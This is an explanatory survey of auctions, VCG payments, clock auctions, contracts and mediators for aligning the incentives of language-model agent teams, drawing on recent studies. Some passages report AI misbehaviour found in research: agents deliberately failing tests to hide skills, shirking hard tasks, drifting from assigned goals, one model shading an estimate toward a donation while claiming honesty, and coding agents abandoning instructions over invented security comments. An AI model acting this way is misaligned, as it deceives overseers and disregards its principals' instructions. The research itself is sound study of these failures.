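# Auctions, votes, contracts, mediators and reputation systems for aligning the incentives of language-model agents at runtime

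## Agents assembled at runtime and the rules placed around them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have their own goals and know things others do not. In an auction, for example, each bidder alone knows what a painting is worth to them, and the auctioneer needs rules under which it goes to whoever values it most. According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Leonid Hurwicz posed the general problem in papers between 1960 and 1973, and AI systems have taken part in mechanisms, and designed them, since 2023. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it run programs, search files and send messages, and companies now put several such agents on one job.

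### Four agents and one budget

Suppose a company wants a new payment page. It starts four language-model agents (a planner, two coders and a reviewer) using a scaffold, the software that gives models prompts, tools, memory and channels to one another. All four share one budget of tokens, the word fragments in which model providers measure and bill text. The company has told the planner to finish by the evening, each coder to get its own module through the tests, and the reviewer to find faults. These instructions conflict, though nobody intended them to. Any tokens coder A uses to polish its module are unavailable to coder B, and every fault the reviewer reports delays the planner.

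Working systems are organised in much the same way. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes one at Cursor, the code-editor company, in which planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor chooses the model for each role separately. In an earlier version, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks by locking a shared file. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. After Cursor removed the locks, the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. This looks like shirking, but poor instructions would also explain it, and Lin attributes a surprising amount of the system's behaviour to prompts.

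Tokens are worth competing for. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token usage alone explained 80% of the variance. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, show how to divide a budget well when nobody has a stake in the answer. Their coding pipeline has four phases (plan, decompose, implement, refine), and a controlling model estimates for each phase a curve

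f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where x is the spending on the phase, a is the highest quality it can reach and b is how fast it gets there. A solver then splits the budget so that the last dollar adds the same amount in every phase that receives any money. With half the money that the pipeline would spend if left alone, one version of this method kept 94.4% of the quality. Asking the model to name a split directly kept 88.1%.

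In ZEBRA the phases don't report their own curves. Suppose that the payment-page company uses the same solver but asks its coders for their curves, since they know their modules best. The solver has 20 million tokens to divide, and both coders' true values are a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 per million tokens. If both report truthfully, each gets 10 million and the modules' total quality is 0.632. If coder A claims a = 1, the solver gives it about 13.5 million and leaves coder B 6.5 million. A's module improves from 0.316 to 0.370, B's drops from 0.316 to 0.240, and the total falls to 0.610. Coder B has the same reason to exaggerate. When both do, the split is even again, but the solver can no longer use the reports to tell when the modules really do differ.

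Coder A's knowledge of its module is private information, meaning something, such as a cost or a value, that an agent knows and the designer and the other agents do not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) identifies three sources of it among language models. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a supervising agent has not read what its sub-agents have read. The supervisor cannot predict a sub-agent's behavior from its weights, the numbers learned in training. And a sub-agent passes on little or none of its reasoning. Private information leads to two problems familiar to economists. An agent can misdescribe itself or its task before the work starts, as coder A did, and it can skimp on the work afterwards where nobody is looking. The owner of a scaffold could in principle log and read almost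 everything, so part of this information is private only because reading it costs too much.

The designer may also not know what an agent can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory for a designer who knows neither the preferences nor the capabilities of the AI agents. The theory relies on the fact that an agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but can't choose to pass one that is beyond its ability. The designer therefore has to worry much more about agents hiding a skill than about agents faking one.

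### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, called gradient updates, each of which makes behaviour that scored well slightly more likely. The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model. Someone later assembles the payment-page team by writing the scaffold and prompts, dividing the work, and perhaps taking the planner from one vendor and the coders from another. No gradient update was therefore based on how well these four agents work together. Each is a runtime agent, meaning a language model that acts on a goal inside a scaffold while its weights stay fixed. Any method for aligning the agents' goals has to work without changing those weights.

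Even if every developer trains its own model well, agents can still come into conflict because they often act for different people or organisations, called their principals. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can both be perfectly loyal and still fight over the price, because loyalty to their principals carries the principals' disagreement over to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. It distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.

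Good behaviour by a single agent can also fail to carry over to a team whose members are all on the same side. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's good result on one task does not show that it will do well on another.

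The transcripts suggest that the sepsis teams did worse than the single agent because their members kept to their own modules, tested the finished program less often, and less often repaired the harm they found. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing harm and repairing it, the single agent's average lead over the team shrank from 24 points to 4. Putting one coder in charge of safety for the whole program and giving everyone a written safety specification helped most. We can learn little about incentives from this experiment, because the agents had no conflicting goals and the remedy was a clearer division of duties with no reward attached. It is good evidence, at least for Claude models, that tests of a model on its own do not predict how a team of copies will behave. *Institutional AI* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion in theory, treating alignment as a property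 of the whole system that must be secured alongside the training of each model.

If one owner trains all the agents together, however, much of the incentive problem goes away before runtime. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to fill every post in a small organisation, in which a chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists and they talk over a message board. The training algorithm gave every agent's tokens the same credit, computed from the reward of the organisation as a whole, so coder A has nothing to gain by taking tokens that coder B would use better. Economists use the word "team" for agents who share one payoff and differ only in what they know. During training, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% towards 60%.

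It is less clear how far such training generalizes. Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, players contributed an average of 81% of what they had at training step 100. This fell to 31% at step 150 and ended a little above 50%. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. So even agents trained on a collective reward cooperated dependably in an unfamiliar game only when the rules let them punish one another. The model is well below the frontier, and larger models might cooperate more readily in unfamiliar games.

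Joint training also requires one party to own all the agents and know in advance which ones will take part. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that agents on a network are of many kinds and often belong to different parties. Even a single owner may choose not to train all its agents together. In its Kimi K2.5 system, the Chinese lab Moonshot trained only the agent that assigns the work and froze the others, because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a shared result. The alternative is to prompt or further train each agent to be considerate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this relies on every user and provider doing so, while competition rewards those who do not.

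### Games, strategies and mechanisms

Game theory describes such situations by the choices open to each agent and the payoff that each gets from every combination of choices. The game most often used to study cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Let both coders depend on some shared code. Each can test it carefully (cooperate) or skip the tests (defect), and testing costs the tester 1 point while bringing the other coder 2. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with coder A's first in each cell:

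| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the others do. Defecting is a dominant strategy for A because it earns 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy if the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a coder who starts testing alone drops from 1 to 0. Many games have equilibria but no dominant strategies. For example, if two agents must write dates in the same format, each does best to use whatever format the other uses.

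An outcome is *efficient* if it maximizes the agents' total payoff. In the table, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 4 points. The prisoner's dilemma is a *social dilemma*, a game in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. In the example, both coders skip the tests and get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Recent language models may not have incentives at all, but Tewolde and colleagues found that they consistently defect when they play such games once, as the theory predicts.

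A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into an outcome and sometimes payments. Novikov defines it formally as a set of messages for each agent and a function from those messages to an outcome. In the example of the budget solver and its two coders, the messages are the curves the coders report and the outcome is a split of tokens. That mechanism has no *transfers*, which are payments in money, credits or points between participants or between a participant and the mechanism.

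A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy in it. Write t for what an agent truly knows, t′ for any false report, F for the outcome that follows from a report, and u for the agent's payoff. Then the condition is

u(F(t), t) ≥ u(F(t′), t)

for every t and t′ and for all possible reports by the others. The solver fails the test, as coder A's exaggeration showed. A rule that gives each coder half the tokens whatever they report passes it, since lying changes nothing, but the result is inefficient whenever one module needs more than the other. Getting truth and efficiency together usually takes transfers, and for trade between a buyer and a seller there is a proven limit to what any rule can achieve.

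### New games and added options

Five kinds of rule are the main candidates for aligning the incentives of language-model agents. An auction collects bids and assigns a task, an item or a block of tokens to the winner at a price the rules determine. A voting rule turns the agents' choices or rankings into one decision for the group. A contract commits agents to payments that depend on what they do. A mediator chooses actions for the agents that decide to delegate to it, following a plan they can read beforehand. A reputation system shows an agent's past conduct to those about to deal with it.

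The designer of an auction or a vote usually creates the game from scratch. Agents cannot bid for tokens, for example, until the scaffold's owner announces the rules. Contracts, mediators and reputation systems mostly change a game that already exists. Tewolde and colleagues note that they use "mechanism" in an unusual sense for this reason. The rules they study leave every original action open and add no payoff that was not already in the system. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives an example of a small change, in which each player picks an action as before and also says whether the mediator may replace it.

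*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who cannot change the game, forbid anything or collect fines, and can only promise payments. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, and if both pick the same machine, each gets half that machine's value. The outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is then the better choice for agent 1 whether agent 2 picks fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2), and the slow machine is better for agent 2 whether agent 1 picks fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). The agents therefore choose different machines, so neither payment is due and the outsider pays nothing.

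It works without any actual payment because separating was already an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in general, the payment needed to make a given outcome dominant is the sum of what each agent could gain by departing from it alone. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, that is 1 + 1 = 2 points, paid every time the agents play.

The available designs depend on who controls what. The owner of a scaffold hands out the tokens and tools and can set up whatever game seems best. Tewolde observes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that on a platform where agents from several providers meet, the designer may have little say over their objectives. The designer may then only be able to add an option or a promise. A promise of payment also requires that the agents believe it and that whoever made it can see what they did. For example, a company that offers a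 coding agent credits for careful testing has to find out whether the tests were careful.

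## What it means to give a language model an incentive

Suppose the payment-page company stops asking its coders for curves and sells them tokens instead. Each coder gets 100 credits and bids for blocks of tokens, under rules meant to make honest bidding a dominant strategy. The company then expects honest bids. Its argument has five premises, and the same five stand behind contracts, votes, mediators and reputation systems:

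1. Each agent has a stable goal.
2. The payments, or whatever else the rules hand out, bear on that goal.
3. Each agent finds the strategy that serves its goal best.
4. Someone enforces the rules.
5. The agents cannot act together outside the rules.

If all five are true, and the designer has got the mathematics right, the agents will play as intended.

An agent that drops its assigned goal halfway through a job doesn't have a stable goal. If credits make no difference to what an agent does, the payments don't bear on its goal. Misplay is any departure from the intended strategy that does the agent no good, such as a bidding error, and it is a failure to find the best strategy. Enforcement fails when an agent skimps on work that nobody checks, or escapes a bad reputation by coming back under a new name. Collusion, where several agents coordinate against the mechanism or against outsiders,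 is action outside the rules. Coder A's exaggerated curve broke none of the five premises, because exaggerating was the best reply to a rule whose mathematics was wrong.

A designer needs to check the first two premises for a language model, but can usually take them for granted with people, because most people want money and keep wanting it.

### Where an agent's goal comes from

The argument doesn't require that a model really wants anything. It is enough that some goal describes its choices well. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, write such a goal as a formula. Leaving out a scaling constant, an agent in a two-player game has the utility

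U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is its own earnings, Y is the other player's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. The coefficients m, q and e set how much earnings, equality and the environment count, and a is the share of the concern for earnings that goes to the other player. Standard auction and contract theory mostly assumes U = X.

That assumption affects how much a designer should pay. In the coders' testing game, testing takes 1 point from the tester and gives 2 to the other coder. If only earnings count, testing changes the tester's utility by −(1 − a) + 2a = 3a − 1, whatever the other coder does. A coder whose a is above one third will therefore test without payment, and a designer who assumed a = 0 would pay 2 points in every round unnecessarily.

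An agent's goal can come from three places. The first is the prompted objective that the scaffold gives the agent, which for coder A is to get its module through the tests. The second is training, which gives the model dispositions, some of them unintended. The third is the principal's interest, here a working payment page, which the prompt may express well or badly. A mechanism should serve the principals, but its payments can influence the model only through the goal it actually follows.

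*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the dispositions of 20 models by having them choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this gap was larger in more capable models. Nearly all of them preferred questions whose ideal answers resemble what they write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards tedious work. If such preferences carried over to bidding for tasks, an agent would ask a higher price for dull work than the work costs its principal.

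An agent's dispositions can also lead it to favour particular models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade text answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. If the payment-page company bought its coders from two vendors, its reviewer might favour one vendor's coders for reasons that no payment rule takes into account.

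### Whether the goal holds still

Simple instructions move models in the expected direction. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4o and two Claude Sonnet models acted as sellers over 60 rounds of auctions. In each round, they set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept. Telling them to seek or avoid risk changed their play predictably. Without such instructions, their reserve prices varied less than people's, with standard deviations of 8 to 12, compared with 23 for human subjects.

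Getting a model to act on exact payoffs is harder. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose patients as ill or not ill, or to defer. Some prompts stated the payoffs for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Yamin and colleagues inferred the payoffs each model was acting on from its decisions and its own probability estimates. These usually moved towards the stated payoffs, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. Adding the true probability of illness to the prompt also changed the inferred payoffs, though it should have changed only the model's beliefs.

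Asking a model about its goal doesn't reliably show how it will decide either. The costs that models reported accounted for between 24% and 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and the wording, while costs estimated from the decisions themselves accounted for 61% to 82%. A designer who writes a payment table into a prompt can therefore expect an agent to follow it roughly. That may be enough when the payments make the intended choice far better than the alternatives, but not when they make it only slightly better.

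Abels and colleagues tested whether models behave consistently across settings. Three mid-sized models took 15 preference tests, most of them established in behavioural economics, and played three social dilemmas against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. The tests did not reliably predict how the models played. Goals fitted to a model's play in one dilemma helped predict its play in the others, so the models had somewhat stable goals, and a trial game is a better way to identify them than a questionnaire. When a persona in the prompt told the models what to value, the fitted goals broadly matched it, with deviations that differed by model and game. Such goals are hard to measure because an agent that contributes little may be selfish or may have failed to think ahead.

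Agents can also drift from their goals during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found that every agent they tested drifted to some degree from its instructions when its environment pushed it toward a competing goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the stock-trading simulation from that report. The system prompt set the goal of maximizing profit, and stakeholders sent messages urging the models to cut emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps.

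Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Given its history, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Even GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt specified that stocks already held were part of the budget, so some of what looks like drift is misunderstanding. These models are about a year old, and their successors may do better. Still, the takeover result is the more worrying one for a team, because its members constantly read and continue each other's work.

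### What a credit is worth

A model has no use for credits outside the scaffold. Within it, the prompt can give the agent a reason to collect credits by telling it to earn as many as it can, but this incentive is only as strong as the model's tendency to follow the prompt. Credits can also be useful for the assigned task. If credits buy tokens, and tokens help coder A get its module through the tests, then coder A has a reason to collect credits even though nobody told it to.

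Auction theory usually defines a bidder's payoff as v − p, the value of what it wins minus the price. If the company sells a single block of tokens and all credits expire afterwards, paying costs a coder nothing. Its payoff is just v, so its best strategy is to bid all 100 credits, however little the block would help. Coder A, which barely needs the tokens, and coder B, which needs them badly, both bid 100, and a coin toss decides who gets them. The company can fix this by selling many blocks and letting the coders keep unspent credits, because a credit spent now can't be spent later, but the problem returns with the last block.

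Several experiments have offered models rewards that don't help with the task. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. This is a weak test, because trying harder would have changed little. Without any promise, the models got every addition right, and they got only 27% of the zero-counting tasks right, probably because they count badly. One model tested in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small Mistral 7B, rated its own motivation at 85 when offered money, up from 81, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01.

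Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a better test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, because they also showed that the quality of the work could change. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece was selected as the best. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the results. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing.

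Urging the models to do well, however, produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Work that would fund a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that would fund nothing. So the quality of these models' writing changed in response to instructions and to harm, but not to rewards that they had ranked highly.

Betley and colleagues found outcomes that did affect models' behavior. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have, and adds that a good cause will get a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. When the donation required an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. In an exploratory experiment, models had to send bitcoin with a tool that always failed. They made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with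 correlations between 0.42 and 0.62.

The two sets of results may differ because changing a number or pressing a button again is easier than writing a better essay, or because Betley and colleagues used stronger models. Neither experiment tested credits that help the agent with its task, though a scaffold's owner can arrange that incentive most easily. The experiments also measured different behaviors, effort and choice. A contract that rewards careful work is effective only if the agent tries harder in response, and Zhou and Ackerman's result is evidence against that. For an auction or a vote, the agent only has to choose differently when the payoffs differ, which models do more readily.

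### Choices under stated payoffs

The broadest evidence on such choices comes from *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,535 scenarios. GPT-5.1 wrote them by turning each suitable risk from a catalogue kept at MIT into a story with the structure of a two-player game. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival decides the same. Each of 15 models played against a copy of itself, and Cobben and colleagues counted how often it reached the outcome with the largest total payoff.

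| Game | Scenarios | What the players face | Best total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | Each gains by defecting | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | Each wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | Cooperating pays most, but only if both do it | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
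| No conflict | 28 | The same outcome is best for both | 100% |

The models reached the best total in 61% of cases overall, but success rates varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. More capable models did not consistently do better.

Behaviour also depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoff numbers to the stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and socially best play fell by 10.6 points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. This supports the premise that payoffs affect what models choose, but it also creates a problem for designers. Nearly every mechanism has to announce its payoffs, so some of its benefit may only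 offset the selfishness that announcing them brings out.

Cobben and colleagues also tried five interventions on six of the models: messages between the players, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five were only text added to the prompt, and nobody paid or enforced anything. The mediator raised the rate of socially best outcomes from 62% to 93%, and contracts raised it by 3 points.

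The models seem to have taken the mediator's recommendation as an instruction, much as Zhou and Ackerman's models responded to urging, so the mediator's success is probably not an effect of incentives. If the 93% counts every scenario equally, the models cooperated in at least 78% of the prisoner's dilemmas, even if every failure occurred there. A player who cared only about its own payoff would have defected despite the recommendation, because defecting is a dominant strategy. In chicken, by contrast, the models did follow the payoffs. When they were told under a contract that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

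### Writing in a shared goal

If instructions work better than rewards, the company could skip the auction and tell all four agents to do what is best for the payment page as a whole. An agent that followed this prompt would have no reason to exaggerate its curve, and the budget solver would work as designed. This is easy for a single owner to do and worth trying before any mechanism.

Prompting agents to share a goal is not an option when they serve different principals. Nobody is entitled to write the prompts of both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and a buyer would replace an agent that cared equally about the seller's profit. Both sides can, however, accept the rules of a marketplace without giving up their own goals.

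Even a single owner often has reasons to assign local goals. Coder A can check whether its module passes the tests but not whether customers will trust the finished page, so passing the tests serves as a proxy for the real aim. The reviewer is useful because it looks for faults regardless of the deadline, and it might report fewer if it shared the planner's goal of finishing by the evening. Such proxies bring back the conflicts that a shared goal would remove. But better proxies might be a simpler remedy than an auction, so this reply is weaker than the one about different principals.

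A model may also fail to follow the shared goal because its training conflicts with it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but kept following instructions that favoured those values. Comments in the code were enough to make agents abandon their instructions, so anyone able to add comments could do the same by inventing a security concern.

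This last reply also counts against mechanisms. An instruction to earn credits is itself a prompt, so a disposition strong enough to override "do what is best for the page" could override it too. A mechanism has the advantage only where its rules constrain the agent whatever its goal, for example when a coder that has spent all its credits gets no more tokens.

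## Auctions and truthful bidding

Suppose the payment-page company has one spare block of tokens to sell. The block is worth 40 credits to coder A, 30 to coder B and 20 to the reviewer, and the agents may keep any credits they don't spend. If the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, coder A gains nothing by bidding honestly, because it pays the full 40 credits that the block is worth to it. It would do best to bid just over 30, but it doesn't know coder B's value and has to guess.

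In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid honestly, coder A wins, pays 30 and gains 10. To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, let v be one bidder's value and m the highest bid among the others.

- If v is above m, bidding v wins at a price of m and gains v − m. Any other bid above m gains exactly the same, since the bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price. A bid below m gains nothing.
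- If v is below m, bidding v loses the auction and costs nothing, and so does any other bid below m. A bid above m wins at a price of m, which is m − v more than the block is worth.
- If v equals m, the bidder's payoff is zero whatever it bids.

So no bid does better than v, whatever the others do. Coder A could bid 35 without harm, but if it bid 25, it would lose the block and its 10-credit gain. If coder B bid 45, it would pay 40 for tokens worth 30 to it. Honest bidding also makes the outcome efficient, because the block goes to the agent that values it most.

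### Larger allocations and reverse auctions

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to any choice among outcomes, such as a division of many blocks at once. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent i reports a value v_i(x) for every possible outcome x. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the largest total, and agent i pays

p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*).

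The first term is the largest total the other agents could have had if agent i had stayed away. The second is the total they actually get, so agent i pays for the loss it causes them. In the token sale, coder B would have won the block if coder A had stayed away, so coder A pays 30. The losing bidders pay nothing because their presence doesn't change what the others get.

The mechanism chooses the outcome x* that maximizes the sum of the reported values. Agent i's payoff is its own true value for x* plus the others' reported values for x*, minus a term that its report can't influence. If agent i reports honestly, the mechanism therefore maximizes the part of agent i's payoff that depends on its report, so honesty is again a dominant strategy.

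With these payments, coder A no longer gains by exaggerating its curve to the budget solver. Quality and credits are measured here in the same unit. Coder B alone would reach a quality of 0.432 with all 20 million tokens, but it reaches 0.316 under the honest split. Coder A pays the difference of 0.116 and is left with 0.20. If coder A exaggerates as before, coder B reaches only 0.240, so coder A pays 0.192 for a module worth 0.370 and is left with about 0.18. Lying still gets coder A more tokens, but the extra tokens cost more than they are worth to it.

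In a *reverse auction*, the bidders are sellers. Suppose the company wants a database script written, and three agents could do the job at costs of 3, 5 and 8 credits. Each agent names a price, and the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest price. If all three bid their true costs, the agent whose cost is 3 does the work and receives 5. It would still receive 5 if it bid 4, and it would lose the job if it bid 6. The company pays 5, though it could have offered 3 if it had already known the agents' costs.

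The proof covers only one agent changing its bid. It doesn't cover a cartel, in which the agent with a cost of 5 agrees to ask for 8, or cases where buyers and sellers both have private values. VCG also needs the exact best outcome, which can be very hard to compute when agents bid on bundles of items. For one broad class of such auctions with m items, Novikov cites a proof that fast truthful mechanisms can guarantee only a share of the best total that shrinks like 1/√m, while fast mechanisms that need not be truthful can guarantee a constant share.

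### A price that rises in steps

A strategy can be dominant without being easy to recognise as dominant. Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, from the point where it first diverges from each alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as that alternative's best possible outcome. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if acting on one's true values is obviously dominant for every agent.

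A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose coder A values the block at 40 and compares bidding 40 with bidding 35. Its worst payoff from bidding 40 is 0, which is less than its best payoff from bidding 35, a gain of 40 if nobody else bids and it gets the block free. Bidding 40 is still never worse than bidding 35, but to see this coder A has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids, case by case.

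In an *ascending clock* auction, planning to leave when the price reaches one's true value is obviously dominant. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which its last rival left. Suppose coder A's value is 40 and the price is 25. If coder A leaves, it gets 0 for certain. If it stays and plans to leave at 40, it gets at least 0. Once the price reaches 40, leaving gives 0 and staying can't give more. Coder A never has to consider what the others might do. The sale ends as before, with coder A paying 30. According to Li, an agent that can't reason case by case recognises a strategy as dominant only if it is obviously dominant.

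The clock auction also requires less trust in the auctioneer. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, an auctioneer who sees a bid of 40 can invent a rival bid of 39 and charge the winner that amount. Novikov reports a theorem by Akbarpour and Li that no revenue-maximizing auction can be one-shot, strategy-proof and free of incentives for the auctioneer to cheat undetected. A first-price auction is not strategy-proof, and an ascending auction is not one-shot. The auctioneer's honesty matters more on a platform that keeps the payments than in a company that sells tokens to its own agents.

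### How language models bid

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether the clock helps language models. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, chosen because they still make mistakes. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn independently from $0 to $49. The price rose by 50 cents at a time, and bidders weren't told when a rival left, so they had no more information about each other than under sealed bids.

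A second test used a mechanism without payments. Four students each rank four schools, and each school has one seat and a fixed priority order over the students. Students apply to their first choices, each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choices until everyone has a place. Ranking the schools truthfully is a dominant strategy for the students. The same procedure could assign agents to tasks. Zhu and colleagues chose priorities for which an obviously strategy-proof version exists. That version asks one student at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left, and a student who says yes is matched to it immediately.

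| Model | Mean bid minus value, sealed | Mean bid minus value, clock | Pairs of schools in the wrong order, full ranking | Wrong decisions, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 16 of 194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 3 of 210 |

All four models bid too low under sealed bids and came closer to their values under the clock. Some sealed bids were off by $10 to $20, and errors that large mostly disappeared under the clock. It is less clear which feature of the clock helps. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people bid better when they saw a clock and learned when rivals left, while bidding step by step added no significant improvement. With language models, a prompt that only described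 the sealed-bid auction as a clock had no reliable effect, since it helped Gemma a lot but hurt Gemini.

The low bids seem to come from a habit that makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Each bidder wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value 60% to 68% of the time whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, and its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. In a second-price auction this is a mistake, because a low bid can lose the item but can't lower the price the bidder pays.

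The results for schools are harder to interpret because the original score counted only pairs of schools in the wrong order. By that score, the one-question-at-a-time version seemed to produce no errors, but a student matched after one answer has ranked no pairs, and a wrong "yes" or "no" may never show up in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescored every decision, and the last column of the table shows the results. These rates can't be compared directly with those for full rankings, so we don't know whether the simpler version reduced errors. Of Claude's 16 errors, 13 were refusals of its favourite school. The prompt may have contributed, since it told students that a school they turned down would remain available, although another student could take it before their next turn.

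### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

An owner who can't change the auction's format can still explain the rules better. Zhu and colleagues added different advice to the sealed-bid auction and to the full school ranking. The table gives the average distance between bid and value, whether the bids were too high or too low, and the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order, which was 4.2% without advice.

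| What the added text did | Bid error without it | Bid error with it | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated why honesty is safe | $3.20 | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Laid out the possible outcomes | $3.20 | $1.29 | 1.7% |
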